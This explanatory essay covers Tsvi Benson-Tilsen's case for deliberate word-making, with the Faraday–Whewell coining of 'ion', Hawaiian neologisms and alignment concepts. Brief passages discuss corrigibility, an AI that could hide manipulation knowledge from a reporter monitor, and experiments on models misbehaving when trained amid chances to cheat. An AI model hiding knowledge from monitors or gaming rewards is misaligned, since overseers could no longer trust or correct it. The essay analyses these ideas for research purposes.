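# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on lexicogenesis, the deliberate making of new words

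## The 2023 essay and what it means by lexicogenesis

Lexicogenesis is the deliberate creation of new words. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis*, argues that people thinking about new things need new words, and that they could get better and faster at coining them, especially by working together. He works on AI alignment and posts online as tsvibt. He published the essay on his blog in May 2023 and crossposted it to the forum LessWrong.

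Alignment is the problem of designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human-level abilities or better, so that it does what people would want. Benson-Tilsen regards the field as preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, questions and methods. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), he said his only credentials were that he had spent about a decade trying to solve the hard problem and had mentored some others, "with unknown success". He was not trying to recruit people to the field. He wrote that stopping research on AGI capabilities matters more than working on alignment, and that alignment is so hard that human intelligence amplification (making people smarter) is a better use of resources.

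He calls the 2023 essay "speculative" and warns that he speaks only English and is not a linguist. In it, he argues that alignment needs concepts that nobody has yet, and that people put off forming new concepts for as long as the old ones will do. He also argues that making words helps to form concepts, and that it is a skill people could improve and share.

### The definition and its limits

The definition starts from a gap. At a given moment a language may have a role in speech or thought that some word ought to fill, and no word fills it. Lexicogenesis is what speakers do when they set out to make one. Benson-Tilsen considered the standard term, "neology", and turned it down, partly because he dislikes the sound of it and partly because it stresses a word's newness to a community. He is after the problem facing the person who has to make the word. He also stretches "lexicogenesis" to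 cover any new piece of language, punctuation and grammar included, which spares him from having to settle what a word is. (Is "ice cream" one word or two?)

Most new words are made from existing words or parts of words. A morpheme is one of the smallest meaningful parts of a word. "Cat" is a morpheme, and so are "un-" and "-ness", which cannot stand alone. Benson-Tilsen lists about two dozen ways speakers make words from morphemes, from other words or from nothing, and jokes that the list is complete. Seven of them serve as examples here.

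| Process | What speakers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Join two words | "lamp" + "shade" → "lampshade" |
| Blending | Run two words together and drop some of the sounds | "smoke" + "fog" → "smog" |
| Clipping | Cut a word short | "facsimile" → "fax" |
| Borrowing | Take a word from another language | Hungarian "kocsi" → "coach" |
| Splitting off an ending | Cut a piece from a word and reuse it | "alcoholic" → "-holic" → "workaholic" |
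| Making an element freely combinable | Attach a familiar element to many new partners | "thingspace" → "-space" → "mindspace" |
| Giving an old word a new sense | Extend a word to something similar | "mouse", the animal → "mouse", the computer device |

The "-holic" and "-space" rows differ from the rest because each provides an element for making more words, whereas a compound is only one new word. "Alcoholic" properly divides into "alcohol" and "-ic", and "alcohol" goes back to the Arabic *al-kuḥl*, so "-holic" meant nothing until speakers split it off. They could then form "chocoholic". Similarly, "-space" can form "policyspace" and "featurespace" as readily as "mindspace".

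Benson-Tilsen's essay is about making words for ideas that somebody already needs to express. He has nothing against words made for fun or as art, but he leaves them out, along with words made just to have more of them and advertisers' inventions such as "satisfectellent", from a Snickers campaign. He also leaves out building whole languages. His wordmaker adds to the language he or she already thinks in, and has to fit each addition to its sounds and grammar. He does not want to narrow the meanings of existing words either. A reformer might want "un-" to mean only "not", as in "unhappy", and never the reversal of an action, as in "untie". Benson-Tilsen thinks this is impossible and would not be an improvement anyway.

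### Whewell, Faraday and the ion

People constantly coin words without any method. Benson-Tilsen's examples include a child who called whiskers a "nose-beard" and the Hupa of California, who named the train with a word meaning "by itself it runs around". He classes most such coining as spontaneous. As an example of deliberate coining that worked, he cites the Cambridge polymath William Whewell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Whewell coined "scientist" in 1833 in answer to a challenge from the poet Coleridge. He coined his best-documented words the following spring to help the physicist Michael Faraday.

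Faraday was studying how an electric current breaks up substances such as water. The constituents appear at two surfaces, where the current enters and where it leaves. Physicists called the ends of the circuit "poles", which suggested that they attracted the constituents, and Faraday doubted that they did. In his letter to Whewell of 24 April 1834, he asked for names that would commit him to as little theory as possible. His friend Dr Nicholl had already suggested some, including "electrolyte" for a substance that a current can decompose, and "eisode" and "exode", roughly a way in and a way out, for the two surfaces. But the last two assumed a single current flowing in one direction, and Faraday expected that view of electricity to be abandoned soon.

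Faraday's solution was to use the Earth as a reference. If the Earth's magnetism comes from currents running east to west around the globe, an experimenter can imagine turning the sample until its current runs parallel to them. One surface then always faces east and the other west, even if the theory of electricity changes. Faraday tried "eastode" and "westode", then "oriode" and "occiode", but gathered that scholars would not accept any of them.

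Whewell answered the next day. In the extract that Today in Science History's *Anode Quotes* reproduces, he recommended "anode" and "cathode", which were genuine Greek words and could mean the eastern and western way as well as the longer compounds could. *Anodos* means a way up and *cathodos* a way down, matching the sun's rising in the east and setting in the west.

Faraday was not persuaded at once. By his letter of 3 May he had put "dexiode" and "skaiode" (from the Greek for right and left) into his proofs, with "stecheon" for the substances that travel to the two surfaces. He preferred the sound of "anode" and "cathode", but everyone he had tried them on at first took "anode" to mean "no way". The compounds he now needed, such as "skaio-stecheon", were so long and harsh that he doubted anyone would use them. He thought it better to have no new word than one unlikely to enter common use.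 In a short note written on a Monday, he offered two more pairs, "voltode" and "galvanode", after the physicists Volta and Galvani, and Nicholl's "alphode" and "betode".

In his letter of 5 May, Whewell answered the "no way" objection on grammatical grounds. The Greek negative *an-* attaches to adjectives and not directly to nouns, so *anodos* cannot mean the absence of a way. To solve the problem with the compounds, he suggested that if the surfaces were the anode and cathode, the substances going to them could be the "anion" and "cation", Greek participles for that which goes up and that which goes down, and the two together could be "ions". He predicted that everyone would accept these terms "in a fortnight".

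The next day, he explained in his letter of 6 May 1834 what was wrong with the other pairs. Faraday needed to express an opposition, but "alphode" and "betode" express only a difference. They are also obviously arbitrary, which might suggest to readers that Faraday thought it absurd to look for a reason behind the difference. Nobody would remember which was which with "voltode" and "galvanode", and historians might later find the reference to Volta and Galvani incongruous. *Ana* and *kata*, meaning "up" and "down", are familiar and opposite, and they don't depend on any theory.

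Faraday wrote back on 15 May that he had adopted the whole set, though he expected to have little occasion for "ions". Some colleagues had objected hotly, but "the tone of objection melted away" when he cited Whewell's authority. In the published paper, *On the absolute quantity of Electricity*, he defined anode and cathode by east and west, as planned. He also explained, in a passage that Today in Science History quotes, that he wanted neutral terms because words that embody a hypothesis continually harm a science by narrowing the habitual view of the people working in it.

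The estimate of a fortnight was far too short. Whewell himself was still suggesting "stechion" as the general term in December. In his later book on Faraday, which Bibliomania carries, the physicist John Tyndall reported that "electrode" and "electrolyte" had become current, "anode" and "cathode" less so, and "ion" least of all. All five words are standard now, and "ion" has long meant an atom or molecule with an electric charge, a concept chemists worked out decades after Faraday chose the word. So the policy of keeping theory out of the names seems to have worked.

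The episode partly supports Benson-Tilsen. Two people made words on purpose, using explicit criteria and considering a dozen or so candidates, and the words lasted. Faraday also reported that the new terms made it easier to express himself. But he had his facts before he wrote to Cambridge, and he could say exactly which gaps he wanted filled. Whewell himself argued, in the 1858 edition of his history of science, that a good descriptive language depends on discovering fixed features in nature, which the terms then mark. A scheme of names drawn up without that knowledge fails in use, he wrote, like a garment that does not fit. On that account, a word secures a discovery already made, which is a more modest role than helping to form the concept.

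### Chemists and the Hawaiian Lexicon Committee

Chemists name compounds by rules, and Benson-Tilsen singles out their nomenclature as highly regular. The name "carbon dioxide" gives the elements in the compound and the number of oxygen atoms, and a chemist who knows the system can name a compound that nobody has made yet. Biologists also have extensive naming codes, but whoever first publishes a new species can choose its name mostly freely. In 1834, while arguing for short words, Whewell told Faraday that chemical notation had been widely adopted and had lasted because it was simple.

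The Hawaiian Lexicon Committee has a harder job, because its requests come from every subject in the school curriculum. Kimura and Counceller (2009), in *Indigenous Language Revitalization*, trace its work to the founding of Hawaiian-language preschools in 1983, whose teachers had no words for "snack" or "playing house". Hawaiian-language teaching in public schools followed in 1987, and mathematics and science had to be translated. In 1988 the organisers recruited seven elders, all native speakers, to approve and create words. The elders could discuss "evolution" or "theory" in Hawaiian but found it hard to make a word for either. They tended to produce descriptions that were too long for everyday use, such as "box that sends out a voice" for a radio. After a year the work passed to a committee of educators, almost all of whom had learned Hawaiian as a second language. Kimura, who has chaired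 it from the start, thinks such learners have an advantage because they have had to study how the language works.

To make a word for biological evolution, they first looked for a verb, since Hawaiian gives precedence to actions and a verb can double as a noun. They decided the word had to convey both descent and a long stretch of time, and almost immediately had candidates for each: *ewe*, family lineage, and *li‘uli‘u*, to pass a length of time. Older words such as *ulukau* gave them a precedent for fusing two words into one. A member then proposed replacing *li‘uli‘u* with *liliu*, from the related language Tongan, which gave *liliuewe*, a more distinctive word that still sounded right in Hawaiian. They swapped *ewe* for *loli*, change, to make *liliuloli* for the evolution of cars or aeroplanes. Another swap produced *liliuwelo* for adaptive radiation, the branching of one ancestral group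 into many specialised forms.

Every word needs approval at two separate meetings, so that members reconsider it. The committee has published ten guidelines, which include doubling part of a word, shortening words before joining them and borrowing from other Polynesian languages. By 2003 its dictionary had more than 6,500 entries, and *Kuene* (Walker, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a web platform through which it published over 400 more in two months. Speakers still decide which words stay in use, and some are unhappy with the process. One university instructor of Hawaiian told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that a small group was making the words and that it was unclear how or why it chose them. Kimura took the disagreement as a sign of growth.

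### Why he sees no shared craft yet

Benson-Tilsen accepts that people have coined words deliberately, sometimes together and systematically. But he denies that this amounts to much of a shared craft, by which he means a body of skill that people refine and pass on. Programmers name things all day, but mostly by stringing existing words together, and they have no guidance when that fails. People who invent languages choose every word carefully, but few find out how well their words work for people who need them to communicate (he considers Esperanto an exception).

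He does not explain why the Hawaiian committee should fall short, and it looks like the best counterexample on his list. It has written guidelines, and many people in schools use its words. Its skill has also spread to another language. Kimura and Counceller report that in 2007 Kimura helped train a new council for Alutiiq, an Alaskan language unrelated to Hawaiian, and that the council later used a similar two-meeting rule. However, both groups mostly make words for things that already have a name and a definition in English, which an alignment researcher's half-formed idea lacks.

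He is less sure about scientists. He writes that they "seem to have some craft" and asks where it is written down. He cites a few handbooks on the Greek and Latin in scientific terms, but Whewell contributed more than a knowledge of roots. Whewell explained in private letters why he preferred "anode" to "alphode". Faraday's paper gave the finished words, their Greek derivations and a brief acknowledgement of two unnamed friends, but not these reasons.

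## Why he thinks alignment research needs new words

Faraday knew exactly what he needed words for, but Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers lack the ideas as well as the names. He argues for a craft of word-making in four steps: alignment needs new concepts, people put off forming them, making words helps to form them, and word-making is a skill that people can improve and share.

These steps are scattered through Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay and a second one he finished that September, and he never sets them out together. If the first two steps are wrong, the shortage of concepts that better word-making is meant to relieve does not exist.

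### Why the vocabulary looks complete

Benson-Tilsen thinks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain, makes it hard to notice when English lacks words for useful ideas. Ideas with names come to mind easily, and people forget the ones without. So if someone checks whether English has enough words by thinking of some useful ideas, almost all of them will have one. He takes the common phrase "which there isn't a good word for" as a sign of how much people forget.

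This removes one reason to think the vocabulary is complete, but it gives no reason to think it is incomplete, since a language with a word for every useful idea would pass the same check. The phrase is better evidence, although anyone who uses it has kept the idea in mind long enough to complain. Benson-Tilsen says that whether the words already exist is a crux for him. He thinks they mostly do not, but he grants that the objection is partly true, and to that extent people also need better ways to find words that others have made.

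His next example is a photograph of a tropical plant. As a "feral botanist", meaning one with no training, he sees a curled dark green leaf with red veins. A trained botanist sees "supervolute vernation" and "scalariform secondary venation". The first term means that a new leaf emerges rolled into a spiral, with one edge tucked inside the other. The second means that the side veins run parallel and evenly spaced, like the rungs of a ladder. Benson-Tilsen concludes that people without the words see less. But he translates both terms into plain English in a few sentences, and a reader can then see the spiral in the photograph without learning "supervolute". The trained botanist's advantage may come from years of comparing leaves, and the terms may be a convenient record of what those years taught. This explanation is closer to Whewell's view of descriptive language.

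He thinks everyone is a feral botanist about minds. He asks the reader to imagine having no words for anything mental, such as "believe", "want" or "remember". People could still say that a woman was walking in a straight line, and step out of her way. But they could not explain that everybody had suddenly started buying toilet paper because they believed there would be a shortage. They also could not tell stories about decisions or conflicts, so they could not build up knowledge of them. Benson-Tilsen believes we still lack adequate words for intelligence, values and learning, and for how something within a mind comes to determine what happens in the world. He mostly asserts this in the 2023 essay rather than arguing for it.

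He thinks the lack of names does the most harm when thinking is going well. For a few minutes or hours, old questions reopen, half-formed concepts connect, and each answer raises more questions. The thinker soon has more ideas than they can hold in memory and loses most of them by the end of the session. An engineer can leave a half-built machine on the bench and come back to it, but someone thinking about minds has no such object, so Benson-Tilsen wants names to serve that purpose. He compares the problem to early computer programs, in which "goto" commands jumped from place to place until nobody could follow the code. Programmers made such code manageable by putting pieces of it into named subroutines, which they could think about one at a time. Many people who do theoretical work will recognise the experience he describes, but his only evidence is introspection, and he cannot say how many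 of the lost ideas were any good.

He borrows further support from Duncan Sabien, who writes about rationality on LessWrong. Sabien was planning a batch of essays that each introduced a term, and wrote *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* to answer in advance the complaint that this was just making up words. (The linguists Sapir and Whorf are associated with the idea that language shapes thought.) Sabien makes five claims:

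- People who draw new distinctions naturally make new terms.
- New terms naturally lead people to draw new distinctions.
- The two processes can work together productively within a culture.
- People will lose whatever their language does not track.
- Treating new distinctions as real things is one of the most productive frontiers of human rationality.

The claim that people lose what their language does not track is a stronger form of the survivorship argument, and Benson-Tilsen quotes it without adding evidence. A commenter on *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* replied that learning someone else's term can make it much harder to look at the subject afresh.

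### Corrigibility and honesty

*A hermeneutic net for agency* (September 2023) gives Benson-Tilsen's fuller argument that concepts are missing. He thinks every promising approach to alignment starts from a pretheoretical concept, an everyday idea that people use before anyone has made it precise. His first example is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He quotes a statement of the problem that he finds compelling, in which the AI sees itself as its programmers do, as unfinished and perhaps badly designed, and thinks it good that people outside want to fix it. If its calculations showed that some drastic action was enormously valuable, it would suspect a mistake and ask before acting.

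That description relies on words such as "error", "correct" and "mistaken". People have a rough idea of what it would be like to think "I am flawed, and my way of fixing my flaws is flawed too". The best-known technical notion of evaluation, the utility function, has trouble expressing this. It scores each possible state of the world, and the agent picks the action it expects to score highest. Such an agent can be wrong about what an action will lead to, but it has no standard by which the scores themselves could be wrong. Benson-Tilsen says that a utility function captures only some of the properties people want from corrigibility, and that other formal proposals capture different ones. He does not list which properties each one captures, which makes the claim hard to check.

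He treats honesty at more length, in a fictional dialogue between Ḥaḥam and Rasha (Hebrew for "wise" and "wicked"). Ḥaḥam plans to build an honest AI, ask it what each of its plans would lead to, and reject the bad ones. Rasha objects that unless somebody has aimed the AI at good outcomes, all of its plans will be bad, and rejecting them all leaves an AI that is aligned only in the sense that a sponge is. Ḥaḥam answers that people could then ask the AI what it is trying to do, and correct that. Rasha asks how he would make the AI honest in the first place, and Ḥaḥam proposes training a second system, a reporter, to find where the first AI stores its information and read it off.

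Trainers can check a reporter on things they know, such as where the cheese is in a maze. Rasha doubts that it would stay accurate on things they cannot check, including any ideas the AI has that are new to humans. It is also unclear what would count as an honest report of such ideas. A chess grandmaster who is "weakening the pawn chain" cannot explain this to a beginner just by listing which piece attacks which, because the beginner needs to learn what a pawn chain is. And if the builders delete whatever the reporter identifies as knowledge of how to manipulate people, they push the AI towards holding the same knowledge in a form that the reporter fails to recognise.

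Benson-Tilsen thinks Ḥaḥam lost the original idea as soon as he tried to make it practical. Honesty was attractive because it seemed comprehensive. An honest speaker reports from the same point of view they plan from, so their reports would reveal any hidden aim. A separate reporter that reads off particular facts doesn't guarantee this.

The dialogue shows how a researcher could slip from a promising idea to a lesser one without noticing, but it is invented, so it isn't evidence that real researchers do this. Ḥaḥam's plan resembles ELK ("eliciting latent knowledge"), a proposal for training reporters of this kind, and Benson-Tilsen adds that its authors seem perfectly aware of how problematic the concepts are. Comprehensive honesty also requires a mind integrated enough to act on a belief in every case or in none. If an AI is not like that, nobody can make it honest in the sense Ḥaḥam first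 intended.

In both examples, the words already exist, but researchers lack a clear enough idea of what "honesty" or "corrigibility" should mean for a machine. The examples therefore support his claim about missing concepts, but they do not show that anyone needs a new word.

Researchers who find a concept inadequate can carry on using it loosely, replace it with a formal version that keeps part of it, or drop it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, sees people failing in both of the first two ways, with some staying too abstract to get much out of their ideas and others formalising too early. Benson-Tilsen thinks dropping a concept is sometimes right. He thinks alignment researchers can do without "anger", for example, but doubts they can do without some idea of wanting. An AI is useful largely because it can work out how to achieve ends, and something has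 to determine what those ends are. He argues that researchers who avoid the question tend to bring the same concept back under another name and in a worse form. He compares them to the programmers in an old joke who avoid the language Lisp and end up writing a slow, buggy version of half of it.

### Why people patch old concepts

Suppose a researcher wants to improve the concept "corrigible" and starts from a sentence that ought to be true: a corrigible agent doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. Neither "optimise" nor "deceive" is clear enough to be much help. One definition of optimising is steering the world into a small set of possible states. But "world" then has to include the agent's own thoughts, because the operators may inspect them and the agent could use them to trick the operators. Before long the researcher has too many open questions to settle any of them. Benson-Tilsen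 calls this infectious questioning.

He thinks most people avoid revising their concepts. In the 2023 essay, he attributes this to cognitive miserliness, the habit of spending no more mental effort than necessary. In the later essay, he describes "just-in-time philosophy", in which people revise a concept only when a problem forces them to, and only as far as that problem requires.

His example is Newcomb's problem, from decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. People who take one box end up richer, yet by a standard argument it is rational to take both, since the million is already there or it isn't. According to Benson-Tilsen, people usually find this weird and move on, patch the old theory, or call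 the problem incoherent. He speculates that timeless decision theory, which recommends taking one box, came from taking the oddity seriously.

He also conjectures that even careful people get stuck because concepts support one another, so changing one can make a person's thinking worse until the related concepts change too. Someone who accepts only small improvements will never get past that stage. He compares the change needed to a climbing move in which the climber lets go of the wall and has to land on several new holds at once. He also says that examples of confusion are hard to convey because each confusion depends so much on what else the person thinks.

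But he reports in the 2023 essay that most alignment researchers he knows of invent words for the concepts they work with, such as "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. So if people in the field are putting something off, it must be the harder work on old concepts such as "goal" and "belief". He also recommends some delay, advising people to coin a word only when they have sentences that need it, just as a programmer writes a rough version first and tidies it up when the code starts to repeat. Delay is a mistake only if it creates more work than it saves. He thinks it sometimes does, and compares it to technical debt, the extra work that piles up when programmers keep building on hasty code. He gives no example from alignment of delay causing extra work.

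### How the hermeneutic net would work

Benson-Tilsen proposes containing infectious questioning with a "hermeneutic net", in which researchers would analyse all the concepts relevant to alignment together. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation. Understanding a text changes how readers see its context, which in turn changes how they understand the text. Benson-Tilsen lists just over a hundred words to start from, including "agency", "belief", "flaw" and "boundary".

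The work might begin with "action". Researchers would collect clear examples and near misses, say what seems essential, find formal definitions that capture part of the concept, and note where people use the word inconsistently. They would also ask whether they could do without the concept. They would stop once it was usable, well before they fully understood it. They might then turn to "decision", which they could provisionally define as an agent's selecting an action. Using their notes on "action", they could try different versions of the two concepts together and see which pair makes the most sense of that definition. After each change, they would recheck the examples and sentences that use the concept. They would also regularly ask which confusions matter most.

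He gives the least detail on where new concepts come from. His instructions for that stage begin "Make concepts, somehow." He then suggests redescribing a thought many times with different emphases, or writing out a long concrete situation and trying to compress it. Someone who finds a worthwhile new concept should make a word for it, but the word can also come first, as a placeholder for whatever idea the thinker will turn out to need. A placeholder could help someone keep returning to an unsolved problem. It could also make an idea seem closer to being worked out than it is, and he gives no example in that passage of a placeholder that worked.

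He calls the net conjectural and untested, just the obvious thing to try first. *A note about differential technological development* gives a reason to want such a shortcut. It argues that reliably aiming an AGI at a chosen task takes "just the right concepts for thinking about minds", and that adding people does little to speed up such work because it is mostly serial, with later steps having to wait for earlier ones. The net would save time only if researchers could prepare many concepts in parallel, and infectious questioning is a reason to doubt that they can.

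### Whether the concepts are really missing

Benson-Tilsen held just as firmly to this view in November 2025, when he advised alignment researchers that they would have to gain new concepts throughout their work, not only at the start. He said they would have to question what truth and goodness are, and even what a concept is. In the comments, he wrote that the field had basically not addressed fundamental questions such as "what are values". When a reader brought up recent experiments, including some on how models become misaligned when they train in environments full of opportunities to cheat, he replied that some of this seemed like good research and helped people see the risks, but that it barely made sense to call it alignment research. He compared most of it to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon by drawing nicer naked-eye sketches of it. He believed some other kind of work would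 get there within decades, but he did not know what it was.

One reader of *A hermeneutic net for agency* thought Benson-Tilsen's list of concepts was far too broad, because many of them, such as probability and information, belong to established sciences and need no philosophical redefinition. The reader wanted researchers to concentrate on subjects that are still confused, such as agency and ethics, and to build theories of them on the established sciences. Researchers would then test these theories on AI agents, both in simulated worlds like those of Minecraft or The Sims and in limited real-life settings. The reader granted that a flaw in an established theory might turn out to be the key to alignment, but didn't think researchers should bet on it.

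Benson-Tilsen thinks the established concept of a utility function loses part of what people want from corrigibility, though he makes no similar complaint about probability. He also denies that any set of concepts is the natural foundation for all the others. Experiments could settle some of what he leaves to argument. For example, researchers could test Rasha's doubt about reporters by training a reporter on easy questions, then checking it on harder ones whose answers they had held back.

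The dispute came up again in February 2026, under the LessWrong post *We are confused about agency*. The phrase is common among people influenced by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for mathematical work on the theory of agents. The post's author sees it as partly a sign of group membership, and is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description. Statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied agency, and they share powerful concepts. Like life, agency may have some general principles and many mechanisms, which would make it more intricate than confusing. The author prefers to work on specific confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

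Benson-Tilsen replied that one could have said the same about biology before Darwin. The author answered that Lamarck already had a theory of how species adapt, false but partly on the right track, and that the understanding of agency is probably more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. Benson-Tilsen wrote back that someone living after Linnaeus had classified the species might also have thought biology was no longer confused, and that biologists in 1900 still knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. He is right that a field can have plenty of results and still lack basic concepts, but one could say this of any science at any date, so it is weak evidence about agency now. His more direct evidence is that he searched several fields for what he needed and found little of it. He admitted that he was "just one guy", and that others would have to make the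 same search before anyone could be fairly confident.

Another commenter objected to calling the field preparadigmatic, arguing that it already has a paradigm, the theory that agents maximise expected utility, and that the anomalies in that theory suggest a better one can be found. The post's author saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. The author also doubted that any finite set of concepts would be enough to understand agency, because agents keep inventing new theory. Benson-Tilsen thought he agreed with that, and had written in 2023 that concepts about agents are provisional because agents change. He still hoped for a core theory of what a mind settles into over time, keeps when it modifies itself, and relies on to determine its effects.

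The two agreed on the narrower claim that researchers lack the concepts they need for alignment, but differed over where to look for them. The author thought that anyone who wants to understand trust between people and an AI should study trust rather than what a mind is. Benson-Tilsen answered that an AI might modify itself, and that nobody can tell which parts of it will last without a general understanding of minds. If so, researchers could develop a good theory of some feature that the AI later discards. The author also asked whether Benson-Tilsen had written about a missing field between AI, psychology and linguistics that he had once described to a colleague. He said he had not, because he had moved out of alignment research and did not know the theory. The closest thing he could point to was the hermeneutic net and three later essays that continue it by examining the concept of values.

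## How he makes a word, with his own coinages as examples

Benson-Tilsen explains how to name an idea in much more detail than how to arrive at one. He offers his advice as starting points rather than numbered steps. He says that someone who needs a word can just make one up and see if they like it, since most words begin that way. His more methodical approach starts from a sentence.

### From a sentence to a word

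The wordmaker writes out the sentence that needs the word, using a rough candidate or a phrase in brackets as a placeholder. A good word will let the wordmaker say what they mean in that sentence, and writing a few more sentences helps to clarify the idea. Benson-Tilsen's "gold standard" for needing a new word is a sentence that is clumsy without it. If existing words express the idea well enough, the wordmaker can stop.

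His one worked example is "attract". He calls it fictional because he pretends that English lacks the word and then rebuilds it. The word should express the idea that one thing brings another closer by pulling on it. He works through only the middle of the procedure, but the earlier steps are easy to supply. The first sentence might be "The magnet [pulls toward itself] the nail."

The next step is to consider examples, counterexamples and borderline cases. The Earth and a falling stone would be another clear example of attracting. A horse pulling a cart is a near miss, because the cart gets no closer to the horse. Someone sweeping dust towards their feet brings it closer without pulling it. So the word should suggest both the pulling and the approach.

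The wordmaker then looks for an existing word by checking synonyms or asking who else must have dealt with the idea. Benson-Tilsen once wanted a word for the set of possible worlds. A day later he remembered that "-space" combines freely, came up with "worldspace", and found that other people already used it. For "attract", English has "draw", which people use for magnets, and a real wordmaker might have settled for it. But "draw" also means to sketch, or to pull out a card or a gun.

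If nothing suitable turns up, the next step is to express the idea in a few short words. Benson-Tilsen gets "pull toward", which he thinks is not bad, but it is a bit long and its two words tend to get separated in use ("pulls the nail toward it"). So he looks for shorter morphemes. Latin often has them, such as the one-syllable "con-" for "together". "Toward" is "ad-", and "pull" is "tract", as in "contract", to pull together. "Adtract" is awkward to say, so it becomes "attract".

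He also suggests that if an idea is hard to name, a wordmaker can try naming its opposite, which may be easier, and add "un-". Another trick is to split an ending off a related word. To name an enzyme that breaks down lactose, a wordmaker could take "-ase" from "diastase", an enzyme that breaks down something else, and make "lactase".

Benson-Tilsen recommends listing at least five candidates, which can be bad or silly. If they are all alike, the wordmaker should work out what they have in common and try something different. Then they hold the idea in mind, say each candidate, and notice whether it fits the idea. He takes this check from Focusing, the philosopher Eugene Gendlin's technique of attending to the vague felt sense of a thought. A bad fit may show what the word is missing, and the next round of candidates should at least avoid that flaw. He also advises leaving the problem alone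 for a while, or asking a friend. He gives no alternatives to "attract", but "inpull" is an obvious one. Anyone could understand it at once, though they might think the nail ends up inside the magnet.

The example makes the method look more reliable than he has shown it to be. He knew the answer before he started, and English got "attract" from Latin, whose speakers had already joined the two parts. He also began with a clear description of the idea, "pull toward". An alignment researcher trying to improve on "corrigible" has no description that clear, and none of these steps is certain to produce one.

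### What makes a word good

Benson-Tilsen lists 18 criteria for a good word and says they overlap, conflict and are too demanding. The first two are about need. Somebody must have something to say, and the word must help them say it better in a sentence. Another is that a word should carve reality at its joints, meaning it should group things that really belong together. A word fails this test if it covers many things without picking out what they share. Saying candidates aloud won't reveal this, because it depends on facts about the things being named. Whewell made this point about names people draw up before they have the knowledge.

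A word is self-documenting if someone who knows the surrounding vocabulary can guess its meaning from its form. "Neologism" is an example for anyone who knows that "neo-" means new and "log" means word. A new word should also be memorable, which rules out names like "nice function".

He also wants words to stay usable as knowledge grows, which he calls "graceful obsolescence". The hippocampus, a part of the brain, is named after the seahorse it resembles, so the name still fit after scientists learned that the hippocampus is important for memory. "Vitamin" fits less well now because it combines "vita", life, with "amine", a type of chemical compound, and most vitamins turned out not to contain an amine group. This criterion conflicts with self-documentation, since the more a name describes, the more of it later research can contradict. Faraday and Whewell partly avoided the conflict by basing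 the names they coined on east and west.

Benson-Tilsen's criteria conflict most openly over length, since he lists both "short" and "long". A short word takes less work to read, say and think. But there are few possible short words, and giving one to a specialised idea makes the idea look more general and established than it is. He does not say how to choose. It would make sense to save short words for ideas that come up everywhere, but a wordmaker can't know in advance how often people will need a new word. They could start with a longer word and let speakers shorten it if it becomes common, as speakers did when they cut "facsimile" to "fax".

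He does not say which criteria decide whether a word spreads. Being short, memorable, easy to pronounce and self-documenting ought to help most, because a stranger notices these things first. Carving reality at its joints matters more to whether the word is worth having. He suggests comparing New Latin, the Latin that scholars wrote from the Renaissance onwards, with modern scientific vocabulary to find out which words succeed, but he has not done this. None of his criteria concerns who proposes the word, though Whewell's authority quietened Faraday's critics.

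A word can also lose its meaning as it spreads. Benson-Tilsen's example is "AI safety", which he says originally meant "AI notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately ungainly name for preventing AI from killing everyone. He wants words to be "anchored", or immune to this kind of drift. He gives no history of the change, but the phrase was clearly vulnerable because "safety" covers biased hiring software and driverless cars as easily as human extinction. "Notkilleveryoneism" would be much harder to apply to other problems, but also much harder to say in a speech or put in the name of an institute. The qualities that help a phrase spread, such as being short and easy to understand, may therefore make it harder to anchor.

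### Words he found, wanted and abandoned

Benson-Tilsen found some of his words in 2023 by asking ChatGPT. He treats language models as an index to language. A wordmaker can ask a model for an existing English or Greek word, an invented word, or roots to combine by hand. He warns that the model "takes some wrangling" and that the user has to exercise taste.

He coined "parathesizer" while looking for a replacement for "tools for thinking". After a long exchange, ChatGPT suggested "paratithemi", a Greek verb for placing things side by side. He recognised the root it shares with the Greek verb behind "synthesis", and made a noun for something that puts things beside each other. He thinks automated tools are well suited to doing this. His 2023 essay also uses the verb "parathesize", for thinkers bringing two ideas together and noticing a shared structure. "Parathesizer" is narrower than "tools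 for thinking", and it may only remind readers who don't know Greek of "synthesizer".

"Upspark" names an idea that flies off during a burst of thinking and is lost unless somebody catches it. ChatGPT produced the word after Benson-Tilsen asked in several ways. It does better by his criteria because it is short, uses two English words, and suggests a spark rising from a fire, his image for that kind of thinking. He got "rimdale" with only a little prodding, when he asked what is to a valley as a foothill is to a mountain. He illustrates it with a photograph of the Fish River Canyon in Namibia. A reader has a fair chance of guessing the meaning from "rim" and "dale", especially with the analogy beside it.

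He says he coined "hookwave" for a certain shape of wave. He does not describe the shape or give a sentence he needed the word for, so the only clue to the shape is the word "hook".

"Codiverge" is a candidate for a word he still wanted. Suppose Alice states a view, Bob disagrees with her, and Carol disagrees with both but has moved away from Alice in roughly the same direction as Bob. Benson-Tilsen puts the idea geometrically. If Alice's view is the point $Z$, Bob's is $X$ and Carol's is $Y$, then the angle at $Z$ is acute, or equivalently

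$$(X-Z)\cdot(Y-Z)>0.$$

For instance, if Alice is at (0, 0), Bob at (3, 1) and Carol at (1, 2) on a plane, the dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so Bob and Carol codiverge from Alice. If Carol were at (−2, 1), the product would be −5 and they would not. The need for such a word is easy to recognise from ordinary arguments, but this one could mislead, because "Bob and Carol codiverge" sounds as if they are moving away from each other. He also wanted a word for the opposite case, but proposed none.

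Some of his other requests are for grammar, such as pronouns that could keep two groups apart in a long sentence. He tried "thar" for some crows on a telephone wire and "yon" for the city dwellers below. He also wanted a word for an expression that somebody uses in two senses without noticing, as Ḥaḥam does with "honesty". He suggested "doubleword" for the expression and "halfword" for each sense.

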